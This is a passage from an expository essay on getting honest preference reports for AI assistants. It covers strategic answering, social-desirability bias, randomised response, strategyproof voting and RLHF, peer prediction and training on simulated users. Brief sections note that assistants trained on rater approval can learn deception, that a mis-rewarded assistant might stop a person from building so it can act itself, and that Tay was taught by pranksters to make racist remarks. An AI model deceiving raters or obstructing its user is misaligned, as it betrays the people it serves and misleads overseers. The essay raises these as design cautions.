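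A robot that expects the person to be teaching it assumes that someone who wanted the second design would have put their block on top to avoid confusion, so it settles on the first design at once. The paper proves that this works in games where the person loses nothing by giving a clear signal, which isn't true of the traveller's rejected flight. The example also involves no human participants, and someone who wanted the second design but happened to start at the side would get the wrong one.

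Taking the traveller's answers literally is the better default for the travel assistant, as long as the assistant also asks a follow-up question. Asking "Was it the layover?" lets the traveller teach the assistant what they prefer without giving up a good flight.

### Adapting to what the system watches

People also adapt to systems that learn from their behavior. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 657 people used a music player the researchers had built for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told about half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and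 told a third nothing new. Songs were random throughout, so only the descriptions differed.

The group that heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the likes group rated 2.9 more songs than the group that learned nothing new, and the listening-time group rated 3.0 fewer. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within five seconds.

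Some participants may have just been following the instructions as they understood them. That would not easily explain the effect of promising recommendations, since the promise contained nothing about which actions mattered. But if people were rating songs to shape their recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, and suggest that people fell back on habits from services such as Spotify.

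The evidence that participants rated songs falsely, rather than just rating more of them, comes from a survey afterwards. One participant admitted giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described steering their own apps in some way. This figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times and averaged the results, which varied widely.

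A traveller might likewise avoid clicking on a cheap flight they would gladly take, for fear of seeing only cheap flights from then on.

### What it costs to steer a system

Steering a system is harder for people whose attention drifts to things they don't much value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who deliberates about whether to open an item but decides impulsively how long to spend on it, and a system built to hold the user's attention for as long as possible.

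Suppose a travel site can show this user photos of luxury resorts, worth 8 to them, or useful flight deals, worth 10. The resorts hold their attention for longer, so the site will keep showing resorts unless the user refuses to open them. Refusing the first one means getting nothing from it, but the site then switches to flight deals. Over five items, that earns 4 × 10 = 40, the same as opening five resorts at 8 each. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five items ahead. The general formula is:

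critical horizon = r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. If the resorts were worth 9, the user would have to look more than ten items ahead to skip them. A less patient user would open them and keep getting more.

A "not interested" button makes this easier, because the user can send the signal without refusing every resort. If resorts hold attention twice as long as flight deals, and pressing the button reduces the user's utility by 1, Shirali's formula for this case gives a horizon of 3.5 items instead of 5.

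These results are theoretical and assume that the system already knows how each type of user behaves. The long horizon also applies only when users who really prefer the resorts dominate the site's default. If enough people want flight deals, each of them can steer the site without looking so far ahead.

An assistant that shares the traveller's goal has no reason to impose this burden. It could offer a "just looking" setting, so that idle browsing doesn't count as a preference.

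### Trying to look good

People sometimes give answers that make a good impression, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. *Disclose with Care* (2026) cites findings that it leads people to under-report or give distorted answers about health, money and ethical dilemmas. For the same reason, a traveller who always books the cheapest flight may claim to care about emissions.

People may find a computer less embarrassing to talk to than a person, but they can feel comfortable and still distort their answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects with an AI interviewer as with a human one. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software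 Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 participants said they felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher, but the study did not compare their answers with any given to a human.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, directly compared AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or a trained human about times when they had needed help with their studies. Students wrote about 65% more text per interview with the AI, which asked more than twice as many questions. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They did not measure honesty, and longer answers are not necessarily less guarded.

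In a medical study, by contrast, people said they would disclose less to a chatbot than to a doctor in person. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. The chatbot differed clearly from the doctor in person, but its difference from the doctor by text chat was not statistically significant. Many people in the text-chat group may not have believed they were chatting with a doctor, since their average agreement with "I think I had a chat with a machine-based agent" was 5.12 out of 7. All participants were also predicting what they would disclose,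 rather than disclosing real symptoms.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is assessing them, because they believe AI values this. In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. In another study, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared when people first wrote down why their assumptions about the AI might be wrong.

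Most of these participants were applying, or imagining they were applying, for a job or a place somewhere, so they had more reason to impress than a traveller does. Still, a traveller might tell the assistant about fares and times but leave out a fear of small planes, thinking a computer wouldn't use that information.

Making the computer friendlier may not solve this. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people told a more humanlike survey chatbot more about themselves, but also slanted their answers more to look good (social desirability bias). None of these studies shows that people are more truthful with an AI. A better test would compare what people tell each kind of interviewer with a record of what they did, such as the flights they booked.

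### Hiding one answer among many

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, encourages people to be honest by making each answer ambiguous. Suppose a company wants to know how many employees have tried to collect air miles by charging it for a more expensive flight than necessary. In one version of the method, each employee privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one say yes and those who roll a six say no, regardless of the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. A yes therefore doesn't prove that an employee booked such a flight, because they may have rolled a one.

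The company can still work out the overall rate. If π is the true share, then:

share saying yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × π

If 40% say yes, π = (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%.

The added noise makes the estimate less precise, so at this rate the company needs about 2.4 times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The method also depends on people following the instructions for their die roll. If half of the innocent employees who roll a one are unwilling to say yes, only about 35% of all employees will say yes, and the company will estimate the true share at 27%.

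Randomised response measures a group and reveals much less about any one person. If an employee says yes, the chance that they did it rises from 35% to 73%, which is some evidence but not enough to justify an accusation. Asking the same person repeatedly, with a new roll each time, would gradually reveal the truth and so remove the protection. An assistant can use the group's rate as a prior for a new customer, but it can't use this method to learn what that customer wants while keeping their preference hidden.

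### Signs of a strategic answer

Repeating or rewording a question won't expose a strategic answer, because the person still has the same reason for giving it, as with the colleague who keeps saying 5. Cen and colleagues note that participants who were already acting strategically in the first session could truthfully say that they hadn't changed their behaviour in the second.

People are more likely to change a strategic answer when they learn it will be used differently. Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. Participants' answers changed more when the assessor switched between human and AI than when it stayed the same. Repeating the questions with the same assessor would not have revealed most of this change.

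The travel assistant can look for similar shifts by varying what it says about how it will use an answer.

| Possible motive | Change in the stated use | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the assistant | "This trip only" instead of "I'll remember this for future trips" | The traveller accepts more flights that are merely acceptable |
| Looking good | An anonymous survey instead of a named profile | The traveller expresses less concern about emissions |
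| Gaining at a colleague's expense | The answer no longer affects which flight the two of them take | The traveller claims a smaller benefit from the short flight |

The assistant should describe only uses it will really make of the answers. Inventing a use to test whether people are honest would deceive them, and those who noticed would have less reason to be honest next time.

An answer may shift for reasons other than strategy. People may think harder when more depends on the answer, or the new description may frame the question differently. The direction of the shift helps to tell these causes apart, since a strategic answer should move towards whatever benefits the person under the stated use. One traveller's changed answer could also be a mistake, so this test works better for a company that can give different descriptions to large random groups.

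Once the assistant has some idea why someone is exaggerating, it can often remove the reason. A "this trip only" setting lets the traveller accept a layover without teaching the assistant to book more of them, and a private profile gives people less reason to try to impress others. Neither would help with the colleague who says 5 but means 1, because exaggerating can still get them the flight they prefer as long as the assistant books whichever flight has the highest claimed total.

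## Rules and payments that reward honest answers

An agent that serves several people can sometimes remove the reason to exaggerate by changing how it combines their answers. Suppose three people share an office and want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the agent uses the average request, honest answers give 21, but the third person can get 25 by asking for 37. If the agent uses the median (the middle request), the result is 20 whether the third person asks for 25 or 37, and asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder. The other two can't gain by lying either, so the median is strategyproof, which means nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others say.

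If the agent averaged the requests, the others would also start to exaggerate. If it accepts requests from 10 to 30 degrees, the first person ends up asking for 10 and the third for 30, while the second can honestly ask for 20. The room settles at 20, as it would with the median, but the agent has learned two false preferences.

The median doesn't account for how far the other requests are from the middle or how much each person cares. Suppose the third person is ill, and each degree away from their ideal bothers them three times as much as it bothers the others. Total discomfort is then 17 at 20 degrees (2 + 0 + 15) and 12 at 25 degrees (7 + 5 + 0), but the median stays at 20. Asking people how much they care would again give them a reason to exaggerate.

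The median works here because each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Suppose instead that the third person is happy at 25 in a T-shirt or at 18 in a jumper, but hates 20. They would be better off asking for 18, because that would move the median from 20 to 18.

### Why no rule works for every choice

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows how unusual the thermostat example is. It covers rules that pick a single outcome from people's preferences without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite.

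Suppose five colleagues vote on a morning, noon or evening flight. Two vote for morning and two for noon. The fifth likes evening best and morning least. An honest vote for evening would leave morning and noon tied, but if the fifth colleague votes for noon, noon wins and they avoid the morning flight.

With only two flights to choose from, a majority vote is strategyproof. The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because there are limits on how people can rank the outcomes. An agent can also use chance, for example by picking a colleague at random and booking that person's favourite flight. Gibbard proved in 1978 that, if people may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either leave the choice to one person or allow only two outcomes.

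Picking a flight at random would stop the colleague who says 5 and means 1 from exaggerating, but the two colleagues would do worse on average than if both were honest and the agent booked the better flight. The short flight gives them a total of 1 and the cheap flight a total of 2, so tossing a coin gives 1.5 on average instead of 2.

### Labelers who want to steer a chatbot

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to people who compare a chatbot's replies. In the paper's model, each of k labelers compares n pairs of replies. A labeler's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and length, and honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer wants the chatbot that gives the labelers the highest average utility, but each labeler wants the chatbot that suits them best, so they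 may answer as if they had different weights.

One labeler can ruin the result by claiming to care about a feature nobody cares about. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about jokes, with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 10 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Reply B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on jokes and 10.1 on emojis, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, A has a total value of 10 and B has 0.1, so the developer trains the chatbot to give A.

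The eleventh labeler now answers as if they cared only about emojis and gave them a weight of 1. B appears to be worth 10.1, so the developer chooses it. The liar gains 0.1, and the group's true total falls from 10 to 0.1. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the developer already knows the claimed weights exactly. The damage depends on the honest labelers having weak preferences. If no weight can exceed 1 and all ten gave accuracy a weight of 1, A would be worth 100 and the developer would choose it despite the lie.

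Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to methods that involve chance to prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. An eleventh reply is everyone's second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them, or 9.9 in total. A method that follows one labeler, whether fixed or chosen at random, gets a total of 1. A method that can only choose between two replies fixed in advance may miss all the good ones. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often real disagreements look like it.

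To do better, the researchers restrict the problem and use a method they call the pessimistic median:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that fit each labeler's answers about equally well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, considering every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Score each possible policy by its worst result across these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

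If the method could use everyone's exact claimed weights, no one would ever gain by lying. But it has to estimate them, and an error can turn a small positive weight negative, so a lie may bring a small gain. The limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The comparisons must be informative about the best policy and every policy that a lie could lead to.

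The added assumption is that the developer can set each feature independently. In the travel example, one flight would have to be both the fastest and the cheapest. The assumption is very restrictive, because it rules out the trade-offs an agent most needs to ask about. When it holds, the best policy raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive, and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. Each feature is then decided by a separate vote between two outcomes, which people have no reason to manipulate.

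Without this assumption, taking the median of each feature can fail. Suppose three colleagues must choose between a short flight, which scores 1 on speed and 0 on low fare, and a cheap flight, which scores 0 on speed and 1 on low fare.

| | Weight on speed | Weight on low fare |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 2 | 8 |
| Second colleague | 9 | 10 |
| Third colleague, honest | 6 | 5 |
| **Median if all are honest** | **6** | **8** |
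| Third colleague, exaggerating | 10 | 5 |
| **Median after the exaggeration** | **9** | **8** |

If everyone answers honestly, the agent books the cheap flight. The third colleague exaggerates and gets the short flight they prefer, although the true totals are 17 for the short flight and 23 for the cheap one. A majority vote between the two flights would have prevented this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that their method approaches the best policy as they add labelers and comparisons. Their bound requires the number of comparisons per labeler to grow faster than the square of the number of labelers. The proof also assumes that the median weight is close to the mean when there are many labelers, which is not true if a minority feels strongly. If 30% of labelers give longer replies a weight of 1 and 70% give them a weight of −0.1, the mean is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so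 the method would choose short replies however many labelers it had.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that a chatbot can be strategyproof without independent features. It can put each choice between two replies to a vote, or pick a person at random each time and answer as they would. This works if people's utilities are again weighted sums of features and add up across questions. A developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that varies its replies can match the average effect of the random picks, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

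Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to a rule that rewards honest answers if it pools everyone's labels without tracking who gave them, and if labelers always choose the reply they prefer. Each label in the pooled data counts as one vote, whereas the methods that failed in Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis reward exaggeration because they estimate how strongly each person cares. Real labelers are less consistent, which leaves some room for manipulation. Someone who would honestly choose a certain kind of reply 60% of the time can gain influence by choosing it every time.

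The result also depends on the chatbot varying its replies in line with the votes. If it always gives the top-scoring reply, it ranks replies roughly by how often they win comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this gives people a reason to misreport.

Picking people at random, like taking the median, gives too little weight to a minority with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit in the worst case, but they found only a limited loss in data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot replies and trolley problems. Still, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have been better off with a model that chose its replies at random.

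### Learning from people's own work

Lying is less attractive when people have to act on the lie themselves. In a multi-principal assistance game, one agent serves several people and tries to maximise their total utility, while each person cares only about their own. The people usually act first and the agent learns from what they do. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite still apply if people care little about the results of their own actions. Finding a good lie is also easy, since a later paper by Fickinger and colleagues gives a fast algorithm for misleading a common method of learning from demonstrations.

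Their remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Suppose one of two colleagues values an hour at $30 but wants the agent to think it is worth much more, so that it books short flights when they travel together. To be convincing, this colleague has to pay $300 extra on each of their own trips for a flight that saves five hours. Those hours are worth only $150 to them, so they lose $150 per trip. If the lie can gain them at most $400 on shared trips, they lose more than they can gain after three trips of their own, when their losses reach $450.

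Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards are whole numbers, the agent makes one choice worth at most M to each person, and people give their own work a weight of w relative to the agent's choice. A lie that spoils someone's own work loses them at least w and gains them at most M, so honesty is best when w is greater than M. Smaller weights also help. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote tactically falls from one third when w is 0 to one ninth when w is 1.

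Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, learned from conversations on Twitter, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

This approach works less well as the agent takes over more of the work, because people's own actions then matter less to them and lying becomes more worthwhile. Honest actions also reveal only people's favourites, not the compromises they would accept. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people choose repeatedly but rewarding each option only the first time they choose it, so that they go on to choose their next favourites.

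### Charging for the effect of a claim

Payments can discourage the two colleagues from exaggerating more directly. If someone's claim changes the booking, the agent can charge them the amount the others lose as a result. Suppose the first colleague claims that the short flight is worth 5. The agent books it, and the second colleague loses 2. The first colleague then pays 2 for a flight that is worth 1 to them, so the lie leaves them worse off. The money shouldn't go to the second colleague, who would then have a reason to exaggerate the loss. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG, mechanism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use similar payments in training language models, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical there.

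The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, from 1964, applies a similar idea to one person. Suppose a traveller has a ticket for the cheap flight, and the agent wants to know how much they would pay to switch to the short one. The traveller states the most they would pay, and a computer then draws a random price between $0 and $400. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the traveller switches and pays the drawn price. Otherwise they keep the cheap flight and pay nothing. The table shows the gains for a traveller who values the switch at $200.

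| Stated price | Gain if the draw is $100 | Gain if the draw is $150 | Gain if the draw is $250 | Average gain over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $42.00 |
| $200 | $100 | $50 | $0 | $50.00 |
| $300 | $100 | $50 | −$50 | $37.50 |

The traveller does best by answering honestly, because the stated price affects whether they switch but not what they pay. But this incentive is weak near the true value. Stating $180 lowers the average gain by only 50 cents.

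The agent also has to carry out the sale. If the switch costs $300 and the draw is $100, somebody has to pay the other $200. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used the method to measure what people would pay for AI-generated text, but did not carry out the transactions, so the bids had no financial consequences.

Many people misunderstand the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave people a card they could exchange for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The best answer was $2, but only 16.7% gave it. Cason and Plott attribute this to a mistake about how the method works. People who think they will receive the price they name have a reason to ask for more. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced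 subjects*, where 7.9% gave the best answer. But in a field experiment in Uganda, about 86% of people made rational bids.

The method may still be useful for comparisons. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 participants an object worth either 30 or 60 units of experimental money. Only 5% of those with the 30-unit object and 13% of those with the 60-unit object asked for the best price, but the average asking prices were 54 and 73. The method put the two values in the right order but shrank the gap between them from 30 to 19. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to answer correctly, so an agent should explain the method carefully and let people practise with an item of known value.

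A traveller may also not know what the switch is worth. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the method can fail when people have to spend effort to find out what something is worth to them. Suppose the switch is worth $300 if the traveller has a meeting that evening and $100 if not, and the two cases are equally likely. Stating $200 without checking the calendar gives an average gain of $50, and checking first raises it to $62.50. If checking is more trouble than $12.50 is worth, the traveller will say $200, and the agent won't learn which case applies.

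### Paying for answers nobody can check

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether an airport lounge was pleasant. It has nothing to sell and no correct answer to check responses against. Paying two visitors only if their answers match would reward them for guessing the majority view. If 80% of visitors find lounges pleasant, someone who had a bad experience might still expect the next visitor to say "pleasant", and so give the same answer.

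Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. Suppose a visitor who found the lounge pleasant should expect the next visitor to say "pleasant" with probability 0.85, and a visitor who found it unpleasant should expect that answer with probability 0.60. The company turns each answer into the matching forecast and pays $1 minus the squared error. If the forecast is 0.60 and the next visitor says "pleasant", the payment is $1 − 0.4², or $0.84. The table shows average payments.

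| | Pay for saying "pleasant" | Pay for saying "unpleasant" |
|---|---|---|
| Found it pleasant, others are honest | $0.87 | $0.81 |
| Found it unpleasant, others are honest | $0.70 | $0.76 |
| Others always say "pleasant" | $0.98 | $0.84 |

A visitor earns the most by answering honestly if everyone else does too. But if everyone says "pleasant" regardless of what they think, each person earns $0.98, compared with an average of $0.85 when everyone is honest. No visitor can earn more by being the only one to answer differently, so they may all keep saying "pleasant", which gives the company no information. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

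The company also has to know how visitors' experiences affect their expectations. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require this knowledge. People give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the average prediction, so answers that are more common than predicted score above zero. If 30% say "unpleasant" and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while "pleasant" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People who had a bad experience tend to think bad experiences are more common than other people think they are, so they expect the honest answer to score well. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The original version needs a large group, and it too has uninformative equilibria.

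Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for eliciting honest answers that can't be checked against the truth, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment with peer prediction, online workers played many rounds and quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Workers on fixed pay were more truthful, but the experiment's design favoured fixed pay because the game was easy to exploit and honest answers took no effort.

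In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most. In one study, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those making real donations gave 44%. Another group, told that honesty would earn them the most, said 47%. This is evidence that the statement works, but it is little evidence about the scoring formula. The statement can also be false, since honesty earns the most only if others are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold.

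A newer scheme, from *Carrot and Stick* (2024), discourages uninformative answers to comparisons by basing each payment on three people's answers. Suppose one traveller says that airline A is better than B. They earn a bonus if a second traveller prefers C to B, and pay an equal penalty if a third prefers C to A. If A really is better than B, C is more likely to be preferred to B than to A, so the bonus is more likely than the penalty. If everyone always picks the first airline listed, the bonus and penalty cancel out. The scheme assumes that people's tastes have enough in common for one person's answers to help predict another's, so it would be a poor way to learn about a traveller with unusual tastes.

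Peer prediction also assumes that people care only about the payment and not about how anyone uses their answers, as *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out. An extra six cents may persuade a visitor with no stake in the lounge's rating to answer honestly, but it won't persuade the colleague who could get a better flight by lying.

### Choosing a rule

If the agent can check even a few answers later, paying for accuracy is better than peer prediction, because a respondent's best answer then doesn't depend on what others say. Companies pay for accuracy when they use known-answer questions to reward effort.

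| People | Payments possible? | Answers checkable? | What to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | A direct question, with settings that remove reasons to exaggerate | The person may still want to make a good impression |
| One | No | Yes | A comparison with the person's own bookings | The bookings may reflect mistakes |
| One | Yes | No | Becker–DeGroot–Marschak pricing, after a practice round | Misunderstanding |
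| One | Yes | Yes | Payment for accuracy | It covers facts and forecasts, not tastes |
| Many | No | No | A majority vote for two options, the median for one ideal point on a line, otherwise taking turns or a random pick | A minority with strong preferences loses out |
| Many | No | Yes | Choices that people make for themselves, at their own cost | The agent learns favourites, not compromises |
| Many, with a stake in the decision | Yes | No | VCG charges | People may be unable or unwilling to pay |
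| Many, with no stake in the decision | Yes | No | Fixed pay, with peer prediction only as an experiment | Low effort under fixed pay, collusion under peer prediction |
| Many | Yes | Yes | Payment for accuracy, including hidden known-answer questions | People with a stake may lie on the questions nobody checks |

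## Training an agent on imperfect answers

Each check and rule described so far deals with one kind of bad answer, and a designer has to decide in advance when to use it. An agent could instead practise on simulated people who answer imperfectly, and learn when to trust an answer, ask again or stop asking. The training repeats five steps.

1. Draw a hidden preference, such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour.
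2. Draw a type of answerer, with a rationality parameter, a lapse rate and perhaps a habit such as always tapping the left flight.
3. Let the agent ask questions and book a flight. It sees only the answers.
4. Reward the agent by what the booking is worth under the hidden preference, minus the burden of its questions.
5. Adjust the agent so that it does more of what earned a high reward, then start again with a new person.

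The fourth step matters most. Suppose 30% of the simulated travellers always tap the left flight, while the rest pick the better flight 90% of the time, and the better flight is equally likely to be on either side. An agent rewarded for booking whatever the traveller tapped gets full marks by asking once and obeying, but it books the better flight only 78% of the time. An agent rewarded by the hidden preference has a reason to repeat the question with the flights swapped and, if the answers conflict, to ask for an explanation in words. If 90% of explanations are right, it books the better flight 95% of the time. (Asking only for the explanation would give 90%.)

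Rewarding an agent for apparent satisfaction has a similar flaw. A traveller who forgets about layovers while booking will thank the agent for a cheap flight they later regret. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, so training an assistant on their approval can encourage deception.

### Scripted teachers

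Early simulated answerers were short scripts. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides one for simulated robots that learn a task by asking which of two clips of their own movement is better. The scripted teacher has access to the true reward for each moment of a clip and answers as follows.

1. If neither clip earns enough reward, it skips the question.
2. If the two clips earn almost the same, it declares a tie.
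3. Otherwise, it picks a clip using the Bradley–Terry formula. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip. With a discount factor of 0.9, a moment ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last one.
4. It reverses its choice with a fixed probability, such as 10%.

Lee and colleagues gave each teacher a single flaw. Two leading methods learned well from teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly when teachers gave wrong answers. When training a four-legged robot to walk, the methods did better with skips and ties than with perfect answers.

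These robots trained on the teacher's answers, and the researchers used the true reward only to score the robots. A robot could therefore learn to walk despite a poor teacher, but it could not learn which questions that teacher answered well.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that tries to remove wrong answers. A program that learns from answers tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual errors, so an answer to which it assigns a very low probability is suspect. The method leaves out suspect answers, except those the program gave less than one chance in a thousand, which it reverses and uses.

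When a scripted teacher reversed 30% of its choices, a robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the method RIME builds on. But this took 20,000 answers, and with 10,000 RIME's success rate was 39%.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward formula written by experts, yet with RIME the robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 answers. Some of the disagreements may have reflected different ideas of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

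For the travel assistant, a filter like this could reverse an honest answer. If nearly everyone prefers cheap flights, the program may assign a very low probability to the answer of a traveller who would pay $300 to save an hour. The filter also can't catch an error that most people share, such as a response to loaded wording, because the program learns to predict it.

Adding noise to a scripted teacher doesn't necessarily make it more like a person. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared their own judgments with those of a scripted teacher that added up the reward in each clip. On every task, they often disagreed with it. In one example, the script didn't account for which way a robot was heading in a maze, which the human teacher had noticed, and making the script more random wouldn't have fixed that.

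Kim and colleagues therefore changed the answer model so that the value of a moment could depend on what came before it and some moments could count more than others. Robots trained on human answers with this model scored 49 on the maze tasks, compared with 20 with the standard model and 59 when trained on the true reward. The researchers gave the human answers themselves, so the study provides little evidence about how ordinary people answer.

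### Practising with a human-like partner

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the full method to an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person can see a plan of the house they want, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

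When trained with a standard method of learning by trial and error, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so it could place the blocks instead.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position in the finished house and predicts the person's next move. The assistant then tries possible actions in simulation. For each one, it samples one of the person's likely moves, updates its estimate of the house, and averages the reward over the houses still possible. If it is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing the block is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4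 points on average. At 40%, placing it is worth −0.2 points, so it is better to wait and see what the person builds.

With a simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the partner had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200.

The result depends on how the simulated partner behaves, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions, four of which are shown in the table. The Boltzmann-rational partner extends the Bradley–Terry idea to many options, so it is more likely to choose a better move than a worse one. Prediction error measures how badly each version predicts the moves of real players building alone.

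| Simulated partner | Prediction error | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Rational planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates real players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates real players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The researchers then paired each assistant with all eight partners. Assistants trained with the rational and Boltzmann-rational partners did worst, and those trained with partners that imitated people and planned ahead did best. This is probably because the rational partners build so quickly and efficiently that an assistant gets little practice with someone who hesitates or misplaces a block. It is another case where a wrong model of how people answer leads to worse results. The comparison somewhat favours assistants trained with human-like partners, because six of the eight test partners came from recordings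 of real players.

Sixteen people then played with an assistant trained with the partner in the fourth row. They needed significantly fewer moves than when building alone and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to copy a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human helper got 4.0. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

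Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would use the task description to judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant that only convinced the simulated person that it had succeeded would then receive little reward.

### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate the exact Bayesian assistant in their flight task, and compared them with models trained on the flight each traveller really preferred.

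Copying an assistant that is often wrong can make sense even when the right answer is available, because the right answer may depend on something the traveller hasn't revealed yet. In the first London example, a single choice of the short flight raised the belief in "time matters most" to 0.88, so 12% of the travellers who make that choice care more about price. Training on true preferences trains the model to recommend the cheap flight to that 12%, although nothing they have said distinguishes them from the rest. The Bayesian assistant recommends the short flight to everyone who made that choice, which is the most a model could learn from that choice alone.

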